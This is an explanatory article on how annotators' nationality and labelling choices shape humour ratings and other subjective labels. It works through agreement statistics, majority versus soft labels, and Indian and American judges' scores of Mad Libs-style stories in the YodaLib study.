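# Annotators' nationality and the reliability of humour ratings and other subjective labels

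## How subjective judgments become labels

Data annotation means labelling texts, pictures or recordings so that a computer program can learn from them. To build a program that recognises jokes, insults or sarcasm, researchers collect thousands of examples, have people judge each one, and train the program to reproduce the judgments. These people, called annotators, raters or judges, are often crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Several people usually judge each text, in case one of them makes a mistake. They rarely all agree, and most datasets reduce their answers to a single label, which developers use to train and test the program.

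This does little harm when the question is whether a photograph shows a cat. With humour, two attentive people can read the same joke and only one of them laugh. Country seems to be one source of such disagreement. Indian and American judges have scored the same comic stories differently, and English speakers from different countries have disagreed about which remarks are ironic. It is hard to tell from a dataset how much country matters compared with other differences between people, because several steps lie between a reader's reaction and the published label, and any of them can remove or introduce a national difference.

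### From five readers to one label

In *ExPUNations*, Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues (2022) gave five annotators a pun from an older collection: "Drinking too much of a certain potent potable may require a leave of absinthe." The annotators came from a team of ten who did such work full-time inside the researchers' organisation, and they judged the pun after a briefing and three trial rounds. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) instead hired strangers through Prolific for HaHackathon, a humour dataset built for a research competition and described in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*. These annotators described themselves as US citizens and native speakers of English. The researchers collected twenty judgments per text, five from each of four age groups.

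Sun and colleagues asked each annotator whether they understood the text, whether they found it offensive, whether they thought the writer intended a joke, and how funny it was on a scale from 1 to 5. All five annotators understood the absinthe pun and thought it was intended as a joke, but their funniness scores were 3, 4, 2, 1 and 2.

All five annotators agreed that the pun is a joke, but their average rating of how funny it is was 2.4. If a developer needed a yes-or-no label and counted scores of 3 and above as "funny", the vote would be two for and three against, and the pun would go into the training data as unfunny. A single label produced this way is called a hard label. Majority vote remains the most common way to get one, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). When developers treat the result as the correct answer, they call it the gold label,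 even though only three of the five annotators' scores support it here.

In humour detection, annotators judge whether the writer meant a text to be funny. In humour rating, they score how funny they find it. HaHackathon's American annotators mostly agreed on which texts were meant to be funny but barely agreed on how funny they were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.736 for detection and 0.124 for rating, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

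Even detecting whether a text is a joke depends partly on subjective judgment. Sun and colleagues started from 1,999 texts, of which 1,908 were puns, but a majority of annotators labelled only 1,449 texts as jokes. At least 459 puns therefore counted as non-jokes in the data they used to train and test their classifiers. For example, four of the five annotators understood "Be True to your teeth, or they will be false to you", but only two considered it a joke.

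Tie-breaking rules also affect the gold labels, but users who download only those labels cannot see the rules. When the twenty votes on a HaHackathon text split evenly, the organisers labelled it humorous. Belay and colleagues report that in AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in African languages, "hate" took priority over the other labels when four annotators split two against two.

### Three reasons for a low score

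A rater may give a joke the lowest score because she has stopped reading carefully, because she does not know a name the joke depends on, or because she understood it and found it feeble. The recorded score is the same in all three cases, but only in the last does it reflect her taste. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes more generally between differences of perspective, where several answers are valid, and errors caused by misunderstanding or drifting attention.

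Of the reasons a reader might not find a joke funny, missing the reference is the most obviously tied to country. Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, discuss a joke in which Donald Trump changes a light bulb because someone told him that Barack Obama had installed it. To get it, a reader has to know that Trump routinely reversed Obama's decisions. A reader who knows this and supports Trump may still not laugh. Knowledge and taste can both vary between countries, and taste also differs between supporters of different parties in the same country.

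HaHackathon gave its raters a separate answer, "I don't get it", for texts that they recognised as jokes but could not follow, which is a sensible way to separate ignorance from taste. But the organisers then counted this answer as 0 when they averaged the scores, reasoning that the humour had failed, and so mixed the two up again. A joke that ten people rate 4 and ten people do not get averages 2.0, the same as a joke that all twenty rate 2. This probably does little damage when Americans rate American jokes, but with foreign raters the same rule would count unfamiliar jokes as unfunny.

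Filters meant to remove careless annotators can go wrong in a similar way. About a fifth of each HaHackathon batch came from a collection of conventional jokes, and the organisers discarded the work of anyone who marked fewer than 60% of these as humorous, which removed 301 of 2,364 sessions. If everyone in the pool grew up with the set-up and punchline of American jokes, someone who fails to recognise that many is probably ignoring the instructions. In a mixed pool, the filter could also remove attentive people who know other comic forms, and the foreign raters it kept would be those most familiar with American comedy.

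A more direct way to separate mistakes from real disagreement is to ask the same annotators again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's answers and reasons without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejects her own earlier answer probably made a mistake, while one who stands by it really disagrees with the others. This method has a problem with jokes, because the second rating can't capture a first reaction.

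### Measuring agreement

Two raters who both call nearly everything funny will agree most of the time whatever they think of particular jokes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 20 jokes. Both call 12 of them funny and both call 3 unfunny, while Ann alone calls 2 funny and Ben alone calls 3 funny. They agree on 15 of 20, so observed agreement is 0.75. Ann said "funny" 70% of the time and Ben 75%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "funny" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 and both "not funny" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, half the observed agreement.

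Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, to numerical scales, and to data with gaps:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement can be measured as the average squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement compares scores that different raters gave the same joke, while expected disagreement compares all the scores, regardless of joke. A difference in generosity between raters lowers alpha but does not affect correlation. If Ann gives three jokes 1, 2 and 3, and Ben gives them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the jokes identically and their correlation is 1. The squared difference on each joke is 4, and the average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0.

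Real panels come close to this. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well strings of emojis, produced by eight AI systems, captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat had at first described as low but positive agreement, and alpha was 0.014. A reader who looked only at alpha would conclude that the raters barely agreed, while one who looked at the correlations and averages would conclude that they agreed somewhat but differed greatly in how generously they scored.

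A low kappa or alpha does not show why annotators disagree. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, point out that annotator error, real subjectivity and vague instructions all lower the figure. High agreement can also be hard to interpret. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and their Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups, was 0.20. A group with detailed guidelines on what to count as hate speech reached 0.78, and a third group, with only a short definition, reached 0.15. The detailed guidelines got people to apply somebody else's definition, and almost certainly did not bring their feelings about hateful speech into line within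 one session.

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which in classical test theory is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the thing measured and not from error. They don't measure validity, which is whether the scores measure the right thing for the people they will be applied to. Suppose 95% of people in one country enjoy a certain kind of joke and 95% in another dislike it. A panel from the first country will be nearly unanimous about such jokes, but its labels will be wrong for almost everyone in the second. No calculation on the panel's answers could reveal the problem, because they don't include the second country's opinions.

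### Leniency and taste

To ask how much country contributes, it helps to split a score into parts. Chew and colleagues build their account of labelling on sums of this kind, with terms for the item, the annotator, the annotator's particular reading of an item, and passing noise. They have no term for country, but one is easy to add:

rating = overall mean + item + country + country-by-item + individual rater + error

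The item term is how much funnier than average a joke is for everybody. The country term is how much higher or lower a country's raters score on all jokes, and the country-by-item term is how far they depart from that general tendency on a particular joke. The individual-rater term is a personal baseline, like the random intercept that *Who and What?* (2026) gives each annotator in judging offensiveness. The error term is everything left over, including one person's particular taste for one joke. Each term is a deviation, so it averages to zero over the jokes, countries or raters it covers.

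The country term measures differences in leniency. Suppose country A gives three jokes average scores of 4, 3 and 2, and country B gives them 3, 2 and 1. B is one point stricter on every joke but ranks them in the same order. The country-by-item term measures differences in taste. If country C scores the same jokes 2, 3 and 4, its overall average equals A's, but its favourite joke is A's least favourite.

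Researchers often standardise scores within each country by subtracting the country's average and dividing by the spread of its scores. A country's average over all the jokes is the overall mean plus its country term, plus any generosity particular to its raters, because the item and country-by-item terms cancel out. Subtracting that average therefore removes the country term but leaves the country-by-item term unchanged. The scores for A and B both become +1, 0, −1. The scores for C become −1, 0, +1, and no shift or stretch of the scale that preserves their order will make them match the other two.

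If one country's raters use the ends of the scale more freely, the gap between countries varies from joke to joke. The model then attributes part of the gap to a country-by-item effect, even though both countries rank the jokes the same way. Dividing each country's ratings by their spread removes this effect. Only a difference in ranking is safe evidence that tastes differ. The method also assumes that both countries rated the same jokes, and it doesn't show whether people in B were less amused or just gave high marks sparingly.

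Differences between individual raters are the bigger worry. Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters shared a language, yet the rater's identity accounted for 29.1% of the variation and the combination of rater and sentence for another 22.9%, compared with 7.3% for the sentence. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied an even more similar panel of three women in their mid-twenties, all native English speakers in one research group, who labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages.

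The average scores given by Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Three people give only a rough estimate, but if raters in general vary that much, two panels of five drawn from the same population will typically differ by about half a point on a five-point scale. A half-point gap between five Indians and five Americans would then not be evidence of a national difference. Having the same people rate more jokes does not help, because generous raters stay generous on every joke. Sadab and Sakhawat found the same limit when they tried to rank their eight AI systems. With three raters, no number of sentences would have given a reliable ranking, but 27 raters would have been enough with the sentences they had.

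### Who is on the panel

As the make-up of a panel changes, the average rating shifts gradually, but the majority vote can flip. If 80% of people in country A and 20% in country B find a joke funny, five raters from A would probably vote it funny, while five from B would probably vote it not funny.

| Raters from A | Raters from B | Chance of the hard label "funny" | Expected soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
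| 5 | 0 | 94% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 85% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 35% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 15% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 5 | 6% | 0.20 |

With three raters from A and two from B, "funny" can get a majority in three ways. All three A raters say yes (probability 0.512), exactly two do and at least one B rater agrees (0.384 × 0.36 = 0.138), or exactly one does and both B raters agree (0.096 × 0.04 = 0.004). The total probability is 0.654. If a B rater replaces one A rater and opinions in both countries stay the same, the probability falls to 0.35.

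Adding raters makes the label more consistent, but the country that supplies more than half of them still determines it. With 500 raters in the same three-to-two proportion, the joke is labelled "funny" more than 99.9% of the time, and with the proportion reversed it almost never is. With only one joke, we also can't tell whether B's raters dislike this joke in particular or are harder to amuse in general. A majority vote does not correct for such differences in leniency. If one country's raters score everything a point lower, they will push borderline jokes into "not funny".

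The last column of the table shows the alternative, a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. A soft label of 0.56 shows that people were split and roughly how evenly. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that discarding this information makes a model falsely confident, because it learns that a joke is funny when almost half the raters disagreed. But the expected soft label ranges from 0.80 to 0.20 as the panel changes, so it still describes the people who voted, as the hard label does, though in more detail.

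It also leaves out who voted which way. A balanced panel would on average give this joke 0.50, the same as a joke that splits each country evenly. Öhman and colleagues show how quite different patterns of individual answers produce identical vote shares for emotion labels. Telling the two jokes apart requires disaggregated labels (the individual judgments with an identifier for each annotator) and a record of where each annotator comes from.

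With that record, one can reweight the answers. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a method from opinion polling that weights each group's answers by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the panel. If the audience for the joke is half A and half B, and the panel has three annotators from A and two from B, the weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for B, and the expected soft label becomes 0.50.

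The researchers tested the idea on simulated annotators of 3,000 real tweets. Half of the simulated population readily saw language as offensive and half did not. When a text classifier was trained on panels with too few of the readily offended, its predicted probabilities drifted from the true share of annotators who had called each tweet offensive. The drift grew as the difference between the two types increased. The F1 score, a standard measure of success at yes-or-no labels, hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only F1 would have missed the problem. Reweighting corrected the probabilities for offensive language, but it brought no clear improvement on the full set of tweets for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. The simulated types differed by a constant shift in probability, which is a difference in leniency, so the experiment does not show how well reweighting works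 when groups take offence at different things.

### Residence, nationality and culture

A rater "from country A" may live there (country of residence), hold its citizenship (nationality) or share its culture, but the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between these. Humour researchers usually want to know about culture, meaning the shared norms and references that let a joke work. Residence and nationality only approximate it.

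An engineer who grew up in Chennai, has an Indian passport and has lived in Texas for fifteen years is American in a dataset that records residence and Indian in one that records nationality. Neither entry is enough to predict whether she will laugh at a joke about a Tamil film star or one about high-school football. The HaHackathon organisers wanted texts and annotators from the same region so that missing cultural knowledge would not affect the ratings, and they selected annotators by self-reported US citizenship. That criterion would exclude the engineer and admit an American citizen who has lived in Lisbon since she was six.

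Some crowdworkers may also not be in the country they appear to be in. When better-paid tasks are open only to residents of certain countries, workers elsewhere have a reason to route their connection through a server in one of them. Their ratings can be careful and honest but still be recorded under the wrong country. If one in five of the raters recorded under B share A's tastes, because they either migrated or masked their location, the measured share in B who like the joke rises from 20% to 32%, and the gap between the countries shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48.

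Mislabelling raters' nationalities thus tends to make national differences look smaller than they are. Other flaws make them look larger. If one country's crowdworkers are mostly young graduates and another's are mostly retired, or if one group reads English as a second language, the effects of those differences will look like effects of nationality.

Papers often omit the details about evaluators needed to compare their ratings by nationality. Loakman and colleagues surveyed 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which people evaluated machine-written humour, irony or sarcasm. Four reported the evaluators' location or nationality, usually using location as a proxy for nationality, and none reported age or gender. One paper included its instructions to participants but blanked out the name of the country.

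### Whether to keep the disagreement

Many researchers now hold that datasets should preserve disagreement because it is information about people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes this case using social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. On that view, annotators are more like voters than faulty instruments measuring one truth, and majority rule needs the same sort of defence as it would in an election. Röttger and colleagues use the term "descriptive annotation" for the corresponding approach, which treats a dataset as a very detailed survey of what people believe. This is expensive because it takes dozens or hundreds of raters per text, while most projects pay for a handful.

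The opposing view is that some tasks need one agreed standard, however much people differ. A social media company, for example, has to apply its content policy to everyone alike, and a model that has learned many private notions of hatefulness is of little use for that. Röttger and colleagues call labelling to a single standard prescriptive annotation. Under this approach, disagreement means that an annotator misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and either can be fixed. Outsiders can at least read the written standard and object to it. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general and criticise only datasets built without choosing between the two, as most had been until then.

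*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that variation comes from misreadings as well as from valid differences of perspective, so keeping every label also preserves the mistakes. How much models gain from keeping them depends on the metric. Öhman and colleagues report from earlier work that models trained on hard labels can score higher on F1, while models trained on soft labels give probabilities closer to the real spread of opinion.

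For humour, the choice differs between the two tasks. Guidelines can do much to settle whether the writer intended a joke. HaHackathon instructed annotators to look for a set-up and punchline or for absurd content, and to disregard whether the text amused them. But guidelines cannot determine how funny a person finds a pun. Setting a single standard for funniness requires deciding whose amusement counts, and a project that averages the ratings of whoever signed up makes that decision implicitly.

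## Indian and American judges of the same comic stories

One way to test whether nationality affects humour ratings is to show the same comic writing to people in two countries. In *Judge me by my size (noun), do you?*, Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2020) did this with crowdworkers from India and the United States. They kept the two countries' judgments separate because they wanted training data for YodaLib, a program that writes funny stories for a chosen country.

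The stories follow the party game Mad Libs, in which players fill the blanks in a short text from hints such as "noun" or "body part". Players normally choose their words before seeing the text, and the humour comes from the resulting nonsense. Here the writers could see the story and were trying to be funny. In a story about Batman, one American called him one of the most "bland" superheroes and had a robber "kiss" Batman's parents after a visit to a bakery. American judges scored this version highly.

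Three writers from each country completed each of 50 stories, and five judges from the writer's own country scored each version from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny). The researchers set ten stories aside as a test, and judges from the other country also scored the versions of those ten, so the comparison between countries uses 30 Indian and 30 American versions.

Writers had to use single English dictionary words and avoid slang and sexual references. An Indian writer could not use a Hindi word, even if Indian readers would find it funnier than any English one. The results are therefore about Indians and Americans playing an American game in English, and are limited evidence about Indian and American humour in general.

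### Choosing the judges

Garimella and colleagues wanted judges who read carefully and could tell a joke from ordinary prose. They gave each candidate seven stories with some words underlined, as if a player had filled them in. Three were unaltered Wikipedia text. People from the candidate's own country had filled in the other four to try to make them funny. To qualify, a candidate had to give all three Wikipedia stories a 0, give at least three of the four comic stories a 1 or more, answer questions about the content correctly, and spend at least four minutes on the task. Fifty of the 60 American candidates passed, compared with 43 of the 100 Indian candidates.

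Careless or automated answers may explain much of this difference. But, as with HaHackathon's filter, an attentive candidate could fail too, here by not finding the comic stories funny. Suppose an attentive American finds each comic story at least slightly funny with probability 0.8. The chance of finding at least three of the four funny is then 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.82. For an attentive Indian with a probability of 0.6, the chance is 0.48. These figures are close to the actual pass rates of 83% and 43%, though they assume no careless candidates. The two groups also read different comic stories, so the Indian candidates may have had weaker ones.

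The filter could have pushed the measured gap between countries in either direction. If the rejected Indians were mostly hard to amuse, the remaining judges were more generous than Indian workers in general, and the Indian scores are too high. The scores are too low if the filter mostly removed the most generous Indians, those who gave points even to Wikipedia articles. Garimella and colleagues give the totals but not the reasons for rejection. They describe the judges who passed as unbiased, which seems too strong for a panel that had to find particular stories funny to join.

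### Removing the American stories

Most of the stories came from an earlier collection of 50. The researchers dropped four with American themes (Kim Kardashian, baseball, the Boston Tea Party and the Statue of Liberty) and wrote four new ones.

Leaving out stories that depend on local knowledge prevents an Indian judge's unfamiliarity with baseball from being mistaken for a difference in taste. It also probably makes the two countries look more alike than they would on everyday comedy, which is full of local references. Any gap measured this way applies only to stories that judges from both countries can follow.

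In this study, though, the removal cannot have changed the scores of the human-written test stories, because all four replacements went into the training set. It could affect only the machine-written stories, by changing YodaLib's training data. The ten test stories included Batman, Valentine's Day and Facebook, and none had a distinctly Indian theme. Indian judges could therefore still have missed American references, a problem American judges had little chance of having with Indian ones.

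### How much five judges can measure

Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.214 among the Indian judges and 0.173 among the Americans. Both are low, though higher than the 0.124 for HaHackathon's American raters. An average of several judges is more reliable than one judge's score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much:

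reliability of an average of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge's score. Using alpha for r is an approximation, but a reasonable one for a rough estimate. For five Indian judges the formula gives 5 × 0.214 / (1 + 4 × 0.214) = 1.07 / 1.856 = 0.58. For five Americans it gives 0.865 / 1.692 = 0.51.

A reliability of 0.58 means that if a second panel of five Indians scored the same stories, its averages would correlate at about 0.58 with those of the first panel. To reach 0.8, a common target, the researchers would have needed about 15 Indian judges per story or 20 Americans.

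Even if Indians and Americans had exactly the same sense of humour, the average ratings of an Indian and an American panel would correlate at only about 0.54, the square root of 0.58 × 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore not be evidence that their tastes differ. Garimella and colleagues do not report the correlation. Their chart of scores lists the ten titles in quite different orders for the two countries, but the caption attributes both halves to American judges, so the chart is weak evidence of a difference in taste.

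### What the judges preferred

YodaLib starts from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The researchers further trained one copy on about 35,000 blog posts by Indians and another on about 33,000 by Americans, so that each would suggest words typical of its country. For each blank, the program collects candidate words, and a classifier trained on one country's judgments ranks the resulting sentences by how likely they are to be funny. The program then joins high-ranking sentences that resemble the story so far.

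For each test story, judges scored ten versions made for India, ten made for the United States, and ten in which unmodified BERT filled the blanks with probable words. Garimella and colleagues also report averages for the judges' three favourite YodaLib versions of each story.

| Stories | Indian judges | American judges |
|---|---|---|
| Indian writers | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| American writers | 1.57 | 1.41 |
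| Unmodified BERT, all ten | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| YodaLib for India, all ten | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| YodaLib for the US, all ten | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| YodaLib for India, best three | 1.94 | 1.56 |
| YodaLib for the US, best three | 2.03 | 1.77 |

Each group of writers had a higher average score from foreign judges than from judges in their own country, but only the difference for Indian writers was statistically significant (1.39 from American judges, 1.17 from Indian judges). Garimella and colleagues noticed this pattern, but they conclude from the first two rows that judges generally enjoy humour from the other country more than humour from their own. This was true of Indian judges, who scored American writers 0.40 points higher than Indian writers. American judges scored the two groups almost the same, with American writers 0.02 points ahead.

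The idea that judges prefer foreign humour therefore depends mostly on one low score, which Indian judges gave to Indian writers. It also does not hold for the machine-written stories, where American judges clearly preferred the version made for Americans. Indian judges preferred the American version too, so YodaLib's tailoring did not work for the Indian audience. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the American classifier had better examples to learn from.

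They also conclude that Indian judges are more lenient, whatever they are scoring. Indian judges gave every set of YodaLib stories a higher average than American judges did, by between 0.22 and 0.38 points. But on the human-written stories the Indian judges averaged 1.37 and the Americans 1.40, which is hard to explain if Indian judges are lenient in general.

A more likely explanation is that Indian judges particularly liked the kind of story YodaLib produces. Its humour comes mainly from words that don't belong, such as "prank" for Valentine's Day. Judges also rated each story's coherence. For the American-written stories, coherence and funniness ratings had a correlation of 0.77 among American judges but only 0.23 among Indian judges. With 30 stories, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Americans may want a comic story to make some sense, while Indians mind less when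 it doesn't. Such a difference in taste would help YodaLib with Indian judges.

The evidence for this is thin. The same people scored coherence and funniness together, so a judge who enjoyed a story may have scored it higher on both. A few generous Indian workers may also have scored a large share of the machine-written stories. Each judge's individual scores would make both possibilities easier to check.

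The "best three" rows call for more caution, because the researchers chose those stories by the judges' own scores. A version with generous judges was more likely to be among the three. Among American judges, this selection raised the score of YodaLib's American version from 1.48 to 1.77. If the reliability of 0.51 also applies to differences between versions of one story, only about half of that increase would remain with new judges, and the score would be nearer 1.63. It may be even lower, since YodaLib's own ratings of its ten versions were almost equal.

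The judges' nationality affects the claim that YodaLib is funnier than people. With all ten versions counted, Indian judges still rated it above both groups of human writers. American judges rated the program and the writers about the same, giving YodaLib 1.32 and 1.48 and the writers 1.39 and 1.41.

### From votes on words to two classifiers

To train the classifiers, the researchers needed to label sentences as funny or not funny, but the judges had voted on individual words. For each word that a writer had filled in, five judges from the writer's country said whether it was funny, and the majority decided. The researchers counted a sentence as funny if at least half of its filled-in words had been voted funny.

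Each step discards some information. If three of the five judges find one word funny in a sentence with two blanks, and none finds the other word funny, the sentence counts as funny with only 3 votes out of 10. A sentence with three blanks whose words get 5, 2 and 2 votes has 9 out of 15, but it counts as not funny because only one of the three words has a majority. The method also cannot record a joke that depends on two words together.

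The resulting counts cast some doubt on the low score for Indian writers. In the training sentences, Indian judges voted 81% of the Indian-written sentences funny, and American judges voted 82% of the American-written ones funny. In the test sentences, the shares were 59% and 91%. Garimella and colleagues infer from the test scores that the average American worker writes better Mad Libs than the average Indian. But a real difference in skill should have appeared in the larger training set too. Much of the gap seems to come from the ten test stories, or from the people who happened to write or judge them.

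Because most sentences counted as funny, the researchers added unfunny ones from Wikipedia until the two classes were equal in size. They replaced a word in each with the word to which the Indian or American language model gave the highest probability. On the validation sentences, which developers use to check a model while still adjusting it, the Indian classifier was right 84.4% of the time and the American one 88.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

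Most of the unfunny sentences used to test the classifiers came from Wikipedia, so these figures do not measure the share of Indian and American humour that a machine can recognise. The make-up of the test sets can be worked out from the published precision and recall. The Indian set had 173 funny and 173 unfunny sentences, and the unfunny ones were 49 failed jokes by Indian writers and 124 sentences from Wikipedia. The American set had 193 of each, with 29 failed jokes and 164 sentences from Wikipedia.

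A program that labelled every Wikipedia sentence unfunny and everything else funny would be wrong only about the jokes that the judges found unfunny. It would score 86% on the Indian set and 92% on the American set, which is better than the real classifiers did. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on these sets without any information about what either country's judges find funny.

The four-point gap between the classifiers is also weak evidence that Indian humour is harder to learn or that Indian judges are less consistent. The American set had fewer failed jokes, which are presumably the hardest sentences to classify, and the Indian judges agreed with each other slightly more than the American judges did. Garimella and colleagues also point to BERT's training, which was mostly on American English, as a cause. When they left the Wikipedia sentences unchanged, the Indian classifier's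 accuracy was only 80.1%, while the American classifier's hardly changed.

The accuracies also don't show that the two classifiers learned different national tastes. Each classifier learned from text that people in its own country wrote and judged, so the accuracies can't separate differences in writing from differences in judging. A better test would give both classifiers the same sentences and check whether each one's labels match its own country's judges more closely.

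### Humour across nations

Cross-national research on humour often asks people about their habits instead of showing them jokes. In *Humor styles across 28 countries* (Schermer, Rogoza and colleagues, 2019), 8,361 people, mostly young adults, rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I enjoy making people laugh". Each person received a score from 8 to 56 for each of four styles of humour: affiliative (amusing others to bring people together), aggressive (teasing and belittling others), self-enhancing (cheering oneself up) and self-defeating (making fun of oneself to please others).

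The survey included the United States but not India. The American average for affiliative humour was 41.35, close to the overall average of 42.01. The published averages and spreads imply that country accounts for about 13% of the variation in affiliative scores and about 9% for aggressive humour. The rest reflects differences between people in the same country and measurement error. Nearly two thirds of the 13% comes from Latvia, Malaysia and Pakistan. Schermer and colleagues advise caution about Malaysia and Pakistan because answers to related statements there were not very consistent. The aggressive scale had this problem in ten countries.

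These scores describe how people say they use humour. Someone who often teases her friends may not laugh at a stranger's insulting joke, so a developer can't use the survey to predict how Malaysians or Canadians would rate a set of texts.

The averages may still be related to what people enjoy. Harms and Lika (2026), in *This is not even funny*, found that countries trade less with each other in film, television and related services when their humour styles differ more, after allowing for other kinds of cultural distance. Yet differences in affiliative humour went with more trade, which shared taste alone does not easily explain. They also cite a direct comparison from the film website IMDb, where 60% of users in the United States and Canada gave *The Simpsons* 9 or 10 stars, compared with 55% in Britain or Germany. That is a small gap for a comedy about American family life, although people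 who dislike a series may not rate it.

LaughLab, an internet experiment led by the British psychologist Richard Wiseman, collected joke ratings on a far larger scale. CORDIS's *Science and society initiative shows Germans have best sense of humour* reports that visitors from Germany found the jokes funniest, followed by those from France and Belgium. Radiolab's *A Joke's a Joke the World Around?* (2010) points out that only people willing to rate jokes online took part. There were also about 40,000 jokes, so visitors from different countries can't all have rated the same ones. The ranking at best measures how leniently people who like joke websites rate jokes.

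A recent study by Yi Cao and colleagues had a much better design for this purpose. *Cultural tightness reduces a person's ability to be funny* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 441 people from China, India, Norway, the United States and Australia rated the same eight jokes and wrote captions for photographs. The researchers classed the first three countries as "tight", meaning strict about social norms, and the other two as "loose". People from the tight countries found the jokes slightly less funny, but the difference was very weak. The two groups differed more in how funny their captions were.

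This doesn't support the idea that Indians are lenient judges of humour. It doesn't refute it either, because Dolan combines the results for the tight countries, and India could differ from China and Norway. The sample of eight jokes is also small.

The caption results share a weakness with YodaLib's training labels. Cao and colleagues had earlier compared Chinese and American students by having native speakers in each country rate their own country's captions. The Chinese captions scored lower, but this may have been because the Chinese raters were stricter, not because the captions were less funny. Two later experiments avoided comparing countries. Students in China and in the United States who had just read about a strict society wrote less funny endings to jokes than those who had read about a relaxed one.

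Groups that give similar average ratings can also differ in taste. Across five studies, *Beyond Laughter* (2026) found that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to appreciate humour with a deeper meaning.

Individual differences seem larger than any of these national ones. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* divided the variation in funniness ratings between the joke, the person and the match between them, in five studies with up to 54,905 participants. The person mattered more than the joke, and the match mattered most. In *Why do people laugh?*, Rosenbusch gives the example that when one person rated a joke 10, another randomly chosen person had an 11% chance of also giving it a 10, while the same person had a 41% chance of giving a different joke a 10.

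Some of the apparent match between a person and a joke is probably momentary. In the second study in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023), 407 people rated the same jokes twice, usually four to seven days apart. Their two ratings of a joke had a correlation of only 0.49. Some of the disagreement among Garimella and colleagues' judges may therefore arise because each judge's own ratings vary from week to week.

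In their first study, Rosenbusch and Visser had 5,473 people in Germany, Britain and the United States rate the same ten jokes and pictures. A model based on other people's ratings of an item and the person's own ratings of the other nine explained 32.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding personality, mood, attitudes and demographic details raised this only to 36.1%. Rosenbusch and Visser do not compare the three countries, so the result does not directly measure the effect of nationality. But it suggests that a developer trying to predict whether someone will laugh should ask about other jokes before asking about background.

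Ratings also varied with how well people understood the English, which matters because many Indian crowdworkers judge in a second language. In the first study, people who said they found the English harder to understand gave higher ratings overall. Rosenbusch and Visser doubted that poor understanding makes jokes funnier, so in the second study they asked about each joke separately, and people gave higher ratings to the jokes they understood better. A panel of second-language readers could therefore give higher ratings than native speakers overall and still mark down particular jokes because of their wording.

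## Humour datasets that use only American raters or do not record nationality

Garimella and colleagues collected ratings in two countries to compare them. Many other humour datasets are meant to give developers one set of labels for training and testing programs. Their makers do not study nationality, but they still have to decide how to handle it. The organisers of HaHackathon hired every rater from one country. The makers of HAHA (Humor Analysis based on Human Annotation), a collection of Spanish tweets, accepted anyone and did not ask raters their nationality.

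### A plan to stop averaging

A year before HaHackathon, Meaney's *Crossing the Line* (2020) criticised humour competitions for averaging all annotators' scores, which treats each joke as having one true level of funniness. People's responses depend on their culture, age, class and mood. Meaney wanted to use only jokes in US English and raters who speak it, so that unfamiliar words and references would not distort the scores. Meaney also planned to group the raters by age, gender or education, and to average within whichever kind of group agreed most. Programs would then have to predict how funny a text is to a particular group, such as people over 55.

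A small trial seemed to support this. Ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten from the oldest age group labelled texts that included a joke about scoring women's looks like a hand of blackjack. Six of the younger people and two of the older ones called the joke humorous, while six of the younger and seven of the older called it offensive. With so few people, the difference over humour could easily be due to chance.

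In the full dataset, raters of the same age group or gender agreed with each other no better than raters in general. The organisers therefore went back to one majority label and one average score per text, and left the raters' ages and genders out of the competition data. They kept the restriction to American raters.

### Intent, funniness and offence

HaHackathon's raters judged separately whether a text was meant to be funny and how funny it was. The organisers added the answer "I don't get it" to the funniness question because four people in a trial had given a score of 1 to texts they recognised as jokes but could not follow.

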